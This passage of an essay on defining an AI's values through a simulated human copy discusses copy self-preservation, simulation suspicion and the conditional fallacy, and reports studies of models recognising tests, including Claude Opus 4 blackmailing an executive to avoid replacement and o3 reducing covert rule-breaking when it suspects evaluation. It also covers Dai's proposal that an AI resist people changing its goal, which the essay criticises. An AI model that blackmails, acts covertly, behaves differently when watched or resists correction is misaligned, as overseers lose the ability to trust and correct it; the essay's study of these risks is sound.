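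Woike and colleagues described accidents in which a person split into two continuers, and varied which of them kept the person's memories, psychology, body, social relationships and possessions. In two studies, 1,525 participants said who the original was. They also divided compensation money between the two continuers in one study and settled inheritance claims in the other. Most relied on memory, personality and psychology, and gave some weight to the body and social relationships. Many identified the original with both continuers, even though this breaks the logical rule that led Parfit and Nozick to their theories.

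These results are fairly encouraging. If Ruth thinks as many of these participants did, her copy may begin with a high value of b.

When people judge whether someone is still the same person, they seem to consider moral character as well as memory. In *The moral self and moral duties*, participants imagined that surgeons had swapped their partner's brain with a stranger's. When the partner's mind was unchanged, 76% said that the patient with the partner's brain was their partner. This fell to 63% when that patient had lost their memories and 51% when they had lost their moral conscience. The share who said that neither patient was their partner rose from 18% to 40% when conscience was lost. Reflection is a much milder change than losing a conscience. Still, if a copy's moral views changed greatly over several centuries, it might stop thinking of itself and Ruth as the same person, and Ruth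 might feel the same way.

Other research on uploading is less relevant to this problem than it seems. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* measured approval of mind uploading with a story in which tiny robots replace a researcher's nerve cells one by one, his mind goes into a computer, and his body collapses. The body dies in the story so that participants would not think of two copies of the same mind. A person could approve of that procedure and still have no settled view about a copy that exists alongside its original.

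Judging that someone is the same person as you is also different from caring about them. Nozick thought that people should care about their continuers in proportion to how close they are, with an extra share for the closest. Woike and colleagues cite research that partly supports this as a description of how people behave. People who feel closer to their future selves tend to save more and are less willing to cheat, and people give their future selves more than others who seem equally similar and deserving. If concern depends on closeness, b will probably fall as the copy's life moves further from Ruth's. On the first day they share every memory except those of the last few hours, but after three hundred years Ruth's whole life is a small part of what the copy remembers.

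However, one of the findings they cite, that people who expected to change gave more to charity, points the other way. If a weaker attachment to one's future self frees concern for other people, a copy that felt unsure who it was might become less selfish overall, and its concern for itself might shift to humanity rather than to Ruth. The participants in all these studies were also ordinary people imagining an unusual event, and none of them had actually learned that the life they remembered belonged to somebody else.

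### Staying alive

The copy will also have interests that Ruth never had. If the designers plan to switch it off once it has answered, it has a reason to delay its answer. It could also return a utility function that gives high scores to worlds in which someone keeps it running.

A copy that exists only as a definition could bring itself into existence, even in Christiano's scheme, where nobody has to run the copy. Its answer there is a mathematical fact about what a person who cared about staying alive would say in the room. If such a person would ask for a place in the world outside, then the defined utility function includes that request, and the AI will use real computers to carry it out.

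How strongly a copy would want to go on living depends on what it thinks it would lose by dying. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* describes an organisation that can no longer afford to run all of its copies of a person. Its author would prefer to save some of them for certain than to gamble on saving all or none, because extra identical copies add little and destroying some takes little away as long as one survives. Someone who felt this way might not mind being a short-lived copy.

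The Branch Line case, which *Can you be selfish without a self?* describes for students, is a harder test. A transporter makes a healthy copy of you on Mars but damages your body, so you will die within a few days. Someone who agrees with Parfit should find some comfort in knowing that the copy will live. In a value proxy the roles are reversed, with Ruth's copy as the dying traveller and the living Ruth as the person on Mars.

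The comfort depends on how similar the copy still is to Ruth. If the designers switch off a copy after an afternoon, it loses only an afternoon that Ruth never had, but after three hundred years it would lose friendships and ideas that nobody else remembers. So the wish to survive would probably be weakest in short test runs and strongest in the long runs that indirect normativity requires.

Designers could look for someone who would not mind. In *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, Oesterheld expects that competition in an economy of emulations would favour those willing to make short-lived copies of themselves. He suggests that such emulations might come to value the group of copies above any individual, much as many people care more about saving a species than single animals. He lists many such possible changes, following the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*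 (2016), and treats each as evidence that should shift a probability by a few percentage points at most.

Choosing a person for this trait would make the copy easier to switch off, but it could also lead the AI to value individual lives less. Ruth's attitude to the death of her copies may be part of her attitude to death in general. If she thinks an individual's death matters little while others like them live on, the AI would take on this view along with the rest of her values.

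### Resenting the work

A copy may object to how people treat it, even if it isn't afraid of dying. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that the methods used to make an AI safe could be seriously wrong if the AI merits moral consideration. Their main example is Emma, an imaginary brain emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers.

The company secretly tests Emma in virtual surroundings, sometimes making her believe she has escaped. When she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tests her again. It often resets her to the state in which she works best. For office tasks, that is just after a nap, at the end of what she believes was a pleasant holiday. It lets her split hard problems among copies of herself that exist only long enough to solve their parts. It also makes her feel stress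 or fear when she has thoughts it doesn't want, until she stops having them.

Bradley and Saad do not predict that this will happen or say that ethical alignment is impossible. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings until someone resolves the ethical problems.

Some of these methods would also make Emma useless as a value proxy. The company gives her a strong aversion to thinking about her own values, which a value proxy has to do. Adjusting her mind deliberately makes her differ from the original, and erasing her memory would prevent her from building on centuries of reflection. A faithful copy of Ruth would therefore escape the worst of what happens to Emma. But the copy would still be confined to Christiano's room, where she could create short-lived copies to share the work. If she came to believe that people were wronging her, she might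 use her answer to punish them or to protect other copies. She might also be right, in which case her anger would be the kind of moral judgement the designers had asked for.

Oesterheld gives reasons to expect less resentment. An emulation usually exists because of a decision by an earlier version of itself, so it may feel responsible for that decision. Emulations created for a particular job may also identify strongly with it. He notes that resentment is still possible, as in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, which begins with a new copy who resents having been created.

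Ruth's consent settles less than it appears to. When she agreed to the scan, she expected one of her two successors to wake up in the laboratory and go home to her family. The other remembers agreeing to that arrangement but got the worse part of it. In Dai's example, too, the person who consents beforehand has both successors in mind, but only one of them has to make the sacrifice.

The designers can reduce the conflict by promising the copy company and a good life after it answers, and by letting it stop work whenever it chooses. The promise would have to hold whatever the answer was, or the copy would have a reason to please them. In a purely mathematical scheme, keeping the promise would take no extra resources, since the designers could define the room so that life in it continues after the copy has returned its utility function. The copy would still have to believe the promise, and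 it would not get back the things that only one person can have, such as Ruth's marriage.

### Cooperation between copies

If the copy makes more copies of itself, as Christiano's scheme allows, the copies will have to decide how to treat one another. Oesterheld expects this to change how emulations reason about decisions. An agent following causal decision theory considers only what its choice would cause, while under some alternatives it also considers what its choice reveals about the choices of agents who think alike. Among humans, this difference matters mainly in thought experiments about exact replicas, but emulations could face such cases in practice.

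Oesterheld's example is an emulation who plays a donation game with 19 copies of herself. Suppose each of the 20 players can give up 1 unit, and every other player then gains 0.5. A player who considers only what her choice causes will keep her unit, because giving it up leaves her 1 unit worse off whatever the others do. If all of them reason this way, they all get nothing. But if she expects the others to decide as she does, she will compare getting 0 when everyone keeps their unit with getting 19 × 0.5 − 1 = 8.5 when everyone gives.

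Giving can benefit her even if the copies don't match perfectly. Let c be how much more likely each of the others is to give if she gives than if she doesn't. Giving is then worth 9.5c − 1 to her, which is positive when c is above about 0.11. Copies that separated only a week ago would probably be well above that.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) shows that such agents' decisions also depend on whether they are selfish or altruistic towards one another. Reasoning about shared decisions can lead even selfish copies to cooperate with one another, but it gives them less reason to cooperate with Ruth, because she makes no matching choice in the room and after enough time will no longer think as they do. The copies could become an efficient group with common interests, such as getting more computing power, that Ruth and other living people do not share.

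The same kind of reasoning could instead protect Ruth if the copies took it further. Each copy could ask which rule Ruth would have chosen, before the scan, for everyone who would later have her memories. In Dai's example, that rule is to give the other person 2 units. A copy that followed it would keep Ruth's promise without deciding whether it was Ruth. Designers could choose someone who already reasoned like this and acted on it even when it meant a personal sacrifice. However, Oesterheld himself thinks that other considerations may make this form of cooperation matter little in practice, even among emulations.

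### Questions in which the copy has a stake

The designers could bar a judge's copy from deciding questions that affect its own interests, just as the judge would withdraw from a case about her own property. They could ask it how to weigh the interests of people born in 2200 against those of people born in 2300, but not how much computing power the AI should set aside for copies.

The rule works well for a copy that answers separate questions. It is harder to apply when the copy must return a utility function that scores every possible world, because many of those worlds contain digital minds. How much such minds matter may be one of the most important things the function has to settle, and every copy has a stake in the answer.

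Even an unselfish copy's values might change once it knows it is a copy. Oesterheld thinks it obvious that emulations would be far less likely than humans to believe that a mind matters less because it runs on a computer. He also suggests that they may care less about preserving nature, since they could visit virtual parks cheaply and would have little fear that destroying nature would destroy them. Choosing an impartial person would not prevent either change. If Ruth is impartial, her copy would give digital minds a great deal of weight once convinced that they could suffer, and it would have more reason than she does to believe this.

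It isn't clear whether Ruth should consider this a mistake. The copy may have learned something from being a digital mind that she could not, or it may have found good arguments for a conclusion that benefits it. She is not neutral either, because she belongs to the group that would have to share its resources. The designers could give questions about digital minds to a panel of living people and copies, and ask the copy only to explain its reasons. The AI's values would then depend partly on the panel, and the designers would have to decide how many seats to give each side.

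## What the copy does if it believes it is being simulated

The copy in the last section knew it was a copy but assumed its answer would decide what an AI did in the outside world. A thoughtful person in its position might doubt that. Christiano credits this objection to Vladimir Slepnev, a writer on decision theory, who pointed out that someone in an idealised hypothetical situation may conclude they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result.

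Ruth's copy could reach this conclusion by careful reasoning. The unlimited computer in its room shows that it isn't living an ordinary life, but it can't tell who arranged the room, or why. Anyone who wanted to simulate Ruth, for whatever purpose, could give the copy the same memories and the same room.

Bostrom made a more general argument in 2003. Suppose that for every person in the physical world there are N people in simulations, and that none of these people can tell from their experience which kind they are. Each of them should then assign probability N/(N + 1) to being in a simulation. Some philosophers object that this argument undermines its own evidence. What we know about the number of simulations comes from observing our own world, and if our world is a simulation, it may be a poor guide to the world that contains the computers.

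The objection helps Ruth at home more than it helps her copy, which doesn't need to estimate N because it can tell from the room that it is simulated. But the copy faces the same difficulty when it tries to work out what the people running the simulation want. All its evidence comes from Ruth's memories or the room, and the simulators could have chosen both.

### How the belief could change its answer

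The copy might stop taking the question seriously. Let q be the probability, in its view, that its answer will affect nothing outside the room. Let L be how much better the outside world would be if the copy answered carefully, and let C be what the care costs the copy, measured in the same units. A copy that values other people's welfare as much as its own should take care whenever

(1 − q) × L > C.

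If L is a million times C, this holds even when q is 0.999, because 0.001 × 1,000,000 is 1,000. So such a copy has good reason to answer carefully unless it is almost certain that no real people would be affected. But such calculations don't usually move people. A copy could accept this one in the first year and, by the fortieth, no longer care much about people it half believed to be fictional.

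The copy might also try to guess what its simulators want and give them that. People have suggested many motives for running a simulation, including scientific curiosity about alien minds, entertainment, altruism and gathering philosophical ideas. The last is close to the real motive in this case, but the copy has little evidence for choosing it over the others. For any answer, it can imagine one simulator who would reward it and another who would reward the opposite, such as one testing whether Ruth is merciful and one testing whether she is firm.

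If the copy thought these equally likely, they would cancel out and it would rely on its own judgement. But it may not think so, because people grow up with stories in which a hidden observer tests someone's goodness. It may then lean towards what a good person is supposed to say, which could differ from what Ruth would conclude if she thought nobody was judging her.

Psychologists see a milder form of this in the laboratory. In 1962 Martin Orne described giving volunteers sheets of random digits to add up and telling them to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next. He expected them to give up quickly, but they carried on for hours. They had no reason to think the task was useful, so they invented a purpose and tried to serve it. Many explained that they took the task for some kind of endurance test. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues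 participants use to work out what an experimenter hopes to see.

The copy might also try to influence the world outside the simulation, which it could do only through the answer it returns. It could return a utility function that gives high scores to worlds in which people release everyone from simulations, as an appeal to whoever reads the answer. The AI would then use real resources to pursue this goal, even if nobody had ever run the copy and there was no simulated person to release.

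The copy's belief that it is being simulated is roughly true, so it is hard to call the result a mistake. The designers want the copy to know more than Ruth, and "I am in a simulation" is something only the copy knows. But this fact is true only of the copy's position, and only because the designers chose to ask their question this way, so the copy hasn't learned anything about the world whose future it is judging. By the first section's standard, Ruth would probably accept a change that came from learning more about her own world, but she would have reason to reject one that came from the copy's guesses about its audience.

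### How people answer when a choice is hypothetical

Nobody has tested people who sincerely believed that their world was a simulation. Economists and psychologists have studied a weaker version of this situation, in which people know that their answers will have no consequences.

People tend to tell economists they would pay more for something, such as the protection of a lake, than they do pay when the money is real. Economists call this hypothetical bias. In a 2001 analysis of earlier experiments, List and Gallet found that people overstated their valuations by a factor of about three on average. Murphy and colleagues (2005) found a median ratio of hypothetical to actual value of 1.35 across 28 studies. The typical bias is moderate, but a few studies found enormous gaps, which make averages in this field much higher than medians.

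Carson and Groves explained in 2007 that if someone thinks a survey can't affect anything they care about, every answer is equally good for them, so economic theory gives no basis for predicting what they will say. A copy that dismissed its stakes as unreal would be in this position. Someone who thinks the survey might affect something they care about has a reason to answer, but it may lead them to answer strategically instead of truthfully. The same would be true of a copy that was trying to please its simulators.

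People have also made different moral choices when they believed the consequences were real. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, adapted the trolley problem, in which a person can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Some participants faced two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. The five mice would receive a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. The shock was fake, but the participants did not know that. Others only read about the situation and said what they would do.

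| | Shock the single mouse | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on paper | 66% | 34% |
| Choice with the mice present | 84% | 16% |

The distance d between the two distributions is 0.18. People's answers to a set of hypothetical dilemmas also did not predict what they did with the mice, although they predicted some of what people felt and thought while deciding. The failure to predict actions is the more worrying result for a value proxy. If everyone had moved in the same direction, designers could correct for it, but they can't easily correct a person's answer if it doesn't predict what that person does.

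Several virtual reality experiments have found a shift in the same direction. Patil and colleagues (2014) gave participants the same dilemmas as text and as scenes on a computer. Many who had disapproved of sacrificing one person to save others when they read about it then made that sacrifice in the virtual scene. Francis and colleagues (2016) found a similar difference in two groups of participants, whose heart rates also rose during the virtual dilemmas.

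Everyone wearing a headset knew that no one would die, so belief in real consequences can't explain the virtual-reality results. Some of the change must come from vividness or from having to act instead of giving an opinion. The mouse experiment varied all three factors at once, so its 18-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of believing that a choice is real.

Real stakes don't always make people act more for the general good. FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012) gave participants the chance to keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. Participants were considerably more selfish when the money and shocks were real than other people had predicted in a hypothetical version. The hypothetical answers moved closer to what people really did as the researchers added detail about the situation.

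That last finding is useful to designers because they can describe a choice to a copy in full, even if they cannot convince it that the choice is real. It is less clear whether they should prefer the answers people give when they believe a choice is real. Someone who says they would spare a stranger pain, and then takes the money, may have stated their considered values correctly the first time. Believing that a choice is real seems to change what people decide, but the experiments don't show that it improves their judgement. In the mouse experiment, for example, it is unclear which group judged better.

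### The conditional fallacy

Philosophers came across the copy's problem long before anyone proposed building a copy. Many have tried to define a fact about a person by what would happen under some condition, such as what the person would choose if they knew everything relevant. Shope (1978) identified a mistake in such definitions, which he called the conditional fallacy. He found it in several well-known philosophers' work, including John Rawls's account of goodness.

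Suppose someone defines an undisturbed lake as one whose surface a swimmer would find still if she went in to check. By this definition, a perfectly calm lake with nobody near it is disturbed, because a swimmer who went in would make waves. The definition fails because the swimmer going in would change the fact it is meant to define.

In general, a definition of this kind has the form

p is true if and only if b would happen if a happened.

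Defining *p* by what would happen if *a* occurred fails when *a* isn't occurring and would help make *p* true or false if it did. Shope observed that people miss this because they check only whether the conditional is true and forget that *p* itself may depend on *a*.

Christiano's room has the same form. Let p be "this future is good by Ruth's values", a be "Ruth reflects in the room for centuries", and b be "she gives this future a high score". If a would change Ruth's values, perhaps by convincing her that she is in a simulation, the definition may give the wrong answer about the values she has now. This objection applies only to changes caused by the room itself, because the designers want good reflection to change her values but added the room just to ask the question.

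The philosopher Robert Johnson applied the fallacy to reasons for action in 1999. On one theory, a person has a reason to do something only if they would want to do it when fully rational. Johnson considered a man with the delusion that he is James Bond, who plainly has a reason to see a psychiatrist. If the man were fully rational, he wouldn't have the delusion, so he wouldn't want to see a psychiatrist. The theory therefore implies that he has no reason to see one.

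Hyun's *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy* includes a case closer to the copy's situation. If Mrs. Prideful realised that she had to deal with someone far more rational than she is, she would lose all her ordinary motives, even the wish to eat when she is hungry. A theory that ties her reasons to what she would want after this encounter implies that she has no reason to eat. She would lose the motives the theory depends on because she noticed something true about her situation, not because her reasoning was damaged.

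Some philosophers think these theories can survive such cases. In *Internalism, (Super)fragile Reasons, and the Conditional Fallacy*, Robertson Ishii defends one against counterexamples that use "fragile" reasons, roughly those that disappear once the person is well enough informed. She treats the conditional fallacy as a related but separate charge. The designers of a value proxy can't wait until this debate is settled, but they can learn from the most popular proposed solution.

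### Asking the ideal self for advice

Treating the ideal self as an adviser avoids this problem. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the ill Lonnie to drink clear fluids. The informed Lonnie may not be thirsty himself, but that doesn't matter because the theory concerns only what he would want for the ill Lonnie.

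Michael Smith, another philosopher, defended the same approach as an account of reasons for action. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, describes the question as what a fully rational version of the agent "would desire that his real-world counterpart do". Smith's example was a squash player who is furious after losing badly. A fully rational version of him would cross the court and shake the winner's hand. But if the furious man got that close, he might hit his opponent with his racket, so his rational self would advise him to walk away.

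Asking what a person's rational self would want for the actual person handles the case of the man who thinks he is James Bond. His rational self doesn't need a psychiatrist but would want the deluded man to see one. This suggests that designers should ask Ruth's copy what it would want for the world Ruth lives in. If they asked what it wanted for itself, it might say it wanted to get out of the room it lives in. A copy that thinks it is in a simulation can still answer the question about Ruth's world, much as Ruth could say what would be good for people in a distant country she had never visited.

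The change in wording is probably worth making, but the adviser still has to answer from its own position. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel pointed out that an ideal adviser might look down on the person it was meant to help. Knowing so much more, the adviser could see that person's life as so limited that they would be better off dead, as some people think they themselves would be after severe brain damage. After three centuries of study, Ruth's copy might come to think the same about everyone outside.

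Sobel also doubted that one adviser could know everything relevant. To compare possible lives, the adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends partly on not knowing the alternatives. His example was an Amish person raised with little experience of the outside world. Someone who already remembers many other kinds of life can't have that person's experience. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that people respond to information according to the personality they already have. Someone who could take in every fact about every possible life would be so different from the actual person that it is unclear why her reactions should have authority for that person.

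A copy that knows its position has the same kind of problem. When asked to advise Ruth, it can still wonder whether she exists. If it thinks its simulators may have made her up, its advice may be as careless as if it were talking about itself. As the last section explained, it may also prefer its own interests to hers.

Philosophers can avoid some of these troubles by stipulating that the ideal self cares only about the actual one, takes its existence for granted and never thinks about its own position. They can do this because nobody has to build the ideal self. Designers have to work with a real copy, and if Ruth's copy doesn't feel this way of its own accord, the only way to guarantee it is to alter the copy, which replaces a situation effect with a copying error.

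### Christiano's later version

Christiano changed his own scheme partly because of such concerns. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is mainly about getting an AI to report what it knows. In its example, an AI guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans make the video look fine by tampering with the camera while someone steals the diamond. The AI must take the tampering into account to predict the video, so in some sense it knows about the tampering, and the question is how to train it to report this.

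Christiano and colleagues suggest that if researchers could get honest answers of this kind, even answers to very narrow questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI. This would require an account of values that relies only on questions an AI could answer.

In 2012, Christiano defined values by what a hypothetical person would say in a hypothetical room. He later said he was dissatisfied with this definition, mainly because an AI might predict the world well enough to gain power without being able to reason about something so abstract. He was also concerned, though less so, that the people in the definition would be very unlike any who exist, and so might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions.

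The new version refers to people living in the real world while an AI protects them. The AI considers the futures it could bring about and predicts how the people in each would judge what happened. A person today can leave a judgement to a slightly later person, who can do the same, until somebody knows enough to decide. The AI needs to make fairly easy predictions about people, as well as predictions about the future that any AI seeking power would need anyway.

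Christiano hoped that the people whose judgements the AI consults would be indistinguishable from people in the actual future. Nobody would then reason that no AI would really create a world like theirs, so they must be one of the people who define the utility function. This directly answers Slepnev. If people can't tell which of the two situations they are in, s₁ and s₀ are the same, and the situation effect is zero. It would be zero even if people in both situations suspected they were hypothetical, since they would all suspect it equally.

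The new version gives up one strength of the old one. An AI can't tamper with a person in a mathematically defined room, but it can certainly tamper with people it lives among. If their conclusions define its goal, it has a reason to corrupt them. In a separate outline, Christiano proposed that people should judge the process as they go. At regular intervals they would look at the person they had become and say what share of their values had been lost by becoming that person. At the end, someone much wiser than the AI would score the outcome from 0 to 1. If the losses are l₁, l₂, …, lₙ and the final score is F, then

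U = (1 − l₁) × (1 − l₂) × … × (1 − lₙ) × F.

Christiano multiplied the scores instead of adding them so that no number of good hours could make up for one in which the AI killed a person and replaced them with an obedient robot. That hour would have a loss of 1, which would make U zero. But multiplication also compounds small losses. With hourly judgements and a loss of only 0.01% each time, people would keep about 0.016% of their values after ten years. To keep 90%, they would have to lose no more than about 0.00012% an hour, and nobody could judge themselves that precisely. Christiano thought this way of combining the scores had many problems but was a promising direction.

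### What people might hide about their own future

A reader who had criticised the 2012 scheme when it appeared questioned Christiano about the new one. The reader suggested that the chain of people leaving judgements to later people might end in a future the AI considers very unlikely. An AI can gain power by predicting likely futures well, the reader argued, so it might not be able to predict much about people in a strange and improbable one. Christiano answered that he wanted to rely only on people very similar to those who will exist, partly because more alien people would be harder to predict and might behave strangely.

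The reader then asked how to get a useful opinion from a person at the far end of the chain, who would be thinking about their own life and problems. The obvious method is to put a copy of that person in a virtual environment, explain the situation of the people at the start of the chain, and ask for advice. But the copy would know that it wasn't living in the real world, which is the problem the new version was meant to remove.

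Christiano replied that each person would judge only their own future, much as they might tell their AI what to do next, so nobody should have to judge a distant world. Suppose that forty years from now Ruth asks her AI to build a city on another planet, and it can't because it didn't gather the resources when it could. She says only that the AI isn't doing what she wants. The AI at the start, which is still choosing among possible futures, predicts her disappointment and picks a different future. Ruth never has to compare the two, and she doesn't know that her complaint leads the AI to choose a future without her.

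This works as long as she doesn't understand what her complaint will do. Christiano conceded that the strong form of the idea probably fails when people do understand. They may grow wiser and realise that something in their past was bad, but keep quiet because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different past, in which they and their children might never exist. He didn't think it was clear how to handle this.

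The harm done by inflated scores depends on their pattern. Suppose three possible futures deserve scores of 40, 70 and 90. If the people in each add 20 points out of loyalty to their own world, the AI receives scores of 60, 90 and 110 and still prefers the best future. If they all report 95 because they want their world to be the one that happens, the AI receives three identical scores and has no reason to work towards the third future. Christiano described the general danger that people might look for any sign that a possible future is "theirs" and prefer it for that reason, which would remove the AI's incentive to gather the resources they will later need.

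He distinguished this from regret about how people's own thinking began. If Ruth wishes in year forty that she had read different books in year one, her starting point has shaped her ability to judge, which is a problem for any scheme based on reflection. Hiding the AI's early mistake is a problem more specific to this scheme. He also argued that other approaches suffer from the same bias at least as badly, for example when human overseers rate the world they live in far above the alternatives.

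That last argument is fair, but it doesn't make the proposal work. The bias also resembles the selfishness of a copy that wants to stay alive, except that here Ruth already has a place in a world and may want to keep it.

### Hiding the situation, disclosing it or making it ordinary

Designers who keep the copy in the first scheme have to decide what to tell it. If they hide its situation, it may give the answers Ruth would give at home. But they would have to take away the unlimited computer and supply a convincing world, and they could not explain what the questions were for. The deception would also have to last. If the copy has a 1% chance each year of working out the truth, it has about a 95% chance of doing so within 300 years (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). A copy that found out after a century would know that the designers had lied to it, and would have more reason to distrust everything else it believed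 about the outside world. The deception would be hardest to keep up with the people designers would most like to use, since someone who thinks carefully about ethics and AI is likely to consider early on that they might be in a simulation.

Telling Ruth about the simulation before the scan avoids deceiving her copy. She can discuss the room, ask how the AI will use her answer, and decide in advance how she wants her copy to treat doubts about its reality. The copy then has a true account of its situation and can try to correct for it. Economists have tried similar warnings to reduce hypothetical bias. Cummings and Taylor (1999) read participants a script that described the bias and asked them to answer as if the payment were real, which brought their answers close to those of people who really paid. List (2001) tried a similar script in sports card auctions, and it worked for inexperienced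 buyers but not for experienced dealers. A warning may therefore have less effect on someone with settled habits, which a copy would have had time to form after centuries in the room.

The copy also can't tell from a disclosure alone whether it is true. The designers may truthfully tell the copy that its answer will define an AI's goal, but a simulator running an experiment on Ruth could tell it the same thing. The copy's trust would have to come from what Ruth learned before the scan.

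Making the situation ordinary, as Christiano proposed in 2021, removes the problem more completely than either of the other approaches, but it limits people to conditions that real people could have. The definition can't include someone who spends centuries in a room with an unlimited computer unless someone in the real future does so. The designers would also have to build an AI that can protect people for as long as they need to think, before knowing what those people will conclude. People may still hide what they know to protect their own world.

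Among the options for a copy in a room, telling it that it is being simulated seems the best, mainly because failure would do less harm. The copy may give distorted advice, but it can warn the designers that its advice might be distorted and recommend ignoring it on some questions. It couldn't give that warning if they had deceived it, because it wouldn't know about the problem.

### Language models that recognise tests

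A learned model of Ruth may never conclude that it is in a simulation, because Ruth never did. But the language model it runs on may detect that someone is testing it and change its answers for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured this ability with 1,000 conversations and task records from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. They asked language models how likely each one was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models and people both did better on records of an AI carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

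Recognising a test matters for a value proxy only if it changes what the model does, and there is some evidence that it can. In experiments that Anthropic published in 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked as an email assistant for an invented company and learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked the model to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

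If we treat blackmail and no blackmail as the only possible answers, the distance d between the two groups is about 0.49, far larger than the 0.18 for the people in the mouse study. But this comparison is less convincing than it looks because the researchers did not assign the belief at random. Whatever led the model to call a situation real in some runs may also have made blackmail more likely. The model may also call a situation a test after settling on a harmless answer.

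Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found better evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information from users, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions and its absence increased them. Part of the improvement may therefore come from recognising the tests, though the two rates alone don't show how much.

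These results come from 2025 models and are only a rough guide to how a person in a room would behave. A model can recognise a test without doubting that the outside world exists. It only has to tell one kind of text from another, often by unnatural details that better-designed tests could remove. Its developers have also trained it to behave well when people are grading it, which gives it a reason to act differently when it detects a test. Ruth has had no such training, though the behaviour of Orne's volunteers suggests that people can acquire a weaker form of the habit in ordinary life.

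The results are more directly relevant to a learned model that designers use as Ruth's stand-in. The model might answer an ordinary survey as Ruth would. But if it were asked from inside a quiet room what an AI should value, it might treat the question as an alignment test and give the answer its developers rewarded. An observer who didn't know Ruth well could easily mistake this for the result of her reflection, especially if the answer was modest and kind.

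## Artificial surroundings and long deliberation

Even if Ruth's copy accepts its situation and stops wondering whether the outside world is real, life in the room could still change its judgement. Sleep, food and company affect how people think, and nobody has ever spent three hundred years on one question.

### The copy's body

In the first section's example, hunger makes people less charitable but also seems to help them care about others who suffer. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* considers a compromise in which the simulated person gets hungry but makes no decisions while hungry. The designers could do this with Ruth's copy by locking the terminal until the copy has eaten, but they would be assuming that hungry people judge worse. That is plausible for a question in logic, but less obvious for a question about how much the rich owe the poor.

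Posture and movement raise the same problem. The essay's author thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and expects anyone the designers choose to have their own habits. If Ruth changes her mind mostly on long walks, a copy that sits at a terminal would start with her opinions but might be slower to revise them. The designers could easily simulate a path through a wood, but they would have to know that the copy needs one, and Ruth may never have noticed that walking helps her reconsider.

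A faithful emulation would also age. Ruth's brain would probably not stay healthy for even one more century, so designers who want three centuries of thought must deliberately make the copy inaccurate by leaving out ageing, while keeping the slow changes in neurons that learning seems to need. Nobody could check the result against a real person, because the longest documented human life lasted 122 years.

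Comfort may matter too. A copy that has been healthy and well fed for three centuries still remembers Ruth's worst illness, but only as a distant event. The designers could schedule some hardship, and the essay briefly mentions periodic stress tests. But going hungry when a meal is certain to follow is a poor guide to living without knowing when you will next eat.

### Dai's supportive environment

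In 2018 Wei Dai suggested that an emulation could live with other people in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, rather than in an empty room. Its circumstances would not change abruptly, and powerful agents in the physical world could not manipulate it. He suggested this because he suspects that people behave sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations and often behave badly outside it. Sudden power could take someone outside that range, and so could a wrong but extremely persuasive argument.

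An AI would probably not have enough computing power to simulate such a community, at least at first, so Dai proposed a hybrid. The AI's final goal refers to what the idealised people would conclude after reflection, but its designers also advise it that it can serve this goal for now by learning from actual people. If actual people later become corrupted, the AI can stop relying on them and work out the idealised people's conclusions directly, provided it has become capable enough.

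One commenter took this to mean that the AI would switch when living people began to contradict one another. Dai replied that it should start estimating the idealised people's views as soon as it can, because living people might all be corrupted in the same direction and still agree. In Dai's view, the AI should also resist living people's attempts to change its final goal.

That last requirement makes the hybrid risky because, although it protects the goal from corrupted people, it also prevents sensible people from fixing a badly designed environment or an inaccurate emulation. When the living and the idealised people disagree, we can't tell from the disagreement which of them has gone wrong. Designers who thought their own definition was more likely to be mistaken than all of humanity was to be corrupted would want living people to be able to overrule the AI.

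Companions are also harder to supply than food or a garden. Every other person in the environment must be a copy too, with their own copying errors, and their opinions will influence Ruth's. If she picks her friends, the group may share her blind spots. Letting the designers pick gives them some influence over the answer, which indirect normativity was meant to prevent.

### Whether sheltered people judge well

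The same commenter thought that real people would often judge their circumstances better than sheltered people reasoning about them from afar. In the commenter's example, the journalist Christopher Hitchens called waterboarding an acceptable way to interrogate someone, then agreed to undergo it and quickly changed his mind. He must already have known that it was very unpleasant, since that is why interrogators use it, but going through it taught him something that descriptions had not. Distributional shift also works in both directions, because a copy that has lived for decades in a peaceful village would be unfamiliar with the troubled lives it has to judge.

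Christiano answered that idealised people can choose the experiences they need. If Ruth's copy thinks that a year of being poor would improve its views on poverty, it can arrange one. Dai added that, unlike real people, the copy would not have to face strange experiences before it was ready. The commenter withdrew the objection.

The reply shows that a sheltered person doesn't have to be ignorant, but it leaves two difficulties. Someone has to suspect that an experience would change their mind before they can choose it, and Hitchens might never have tried waterboarding if nobody had offered. A chosen ordeal also differs from an imposed one, because a volunteer can usually stop it. The commenter also worried that an idealised person might decline to be waterboarded even though the experience would help them decide what is good for others.

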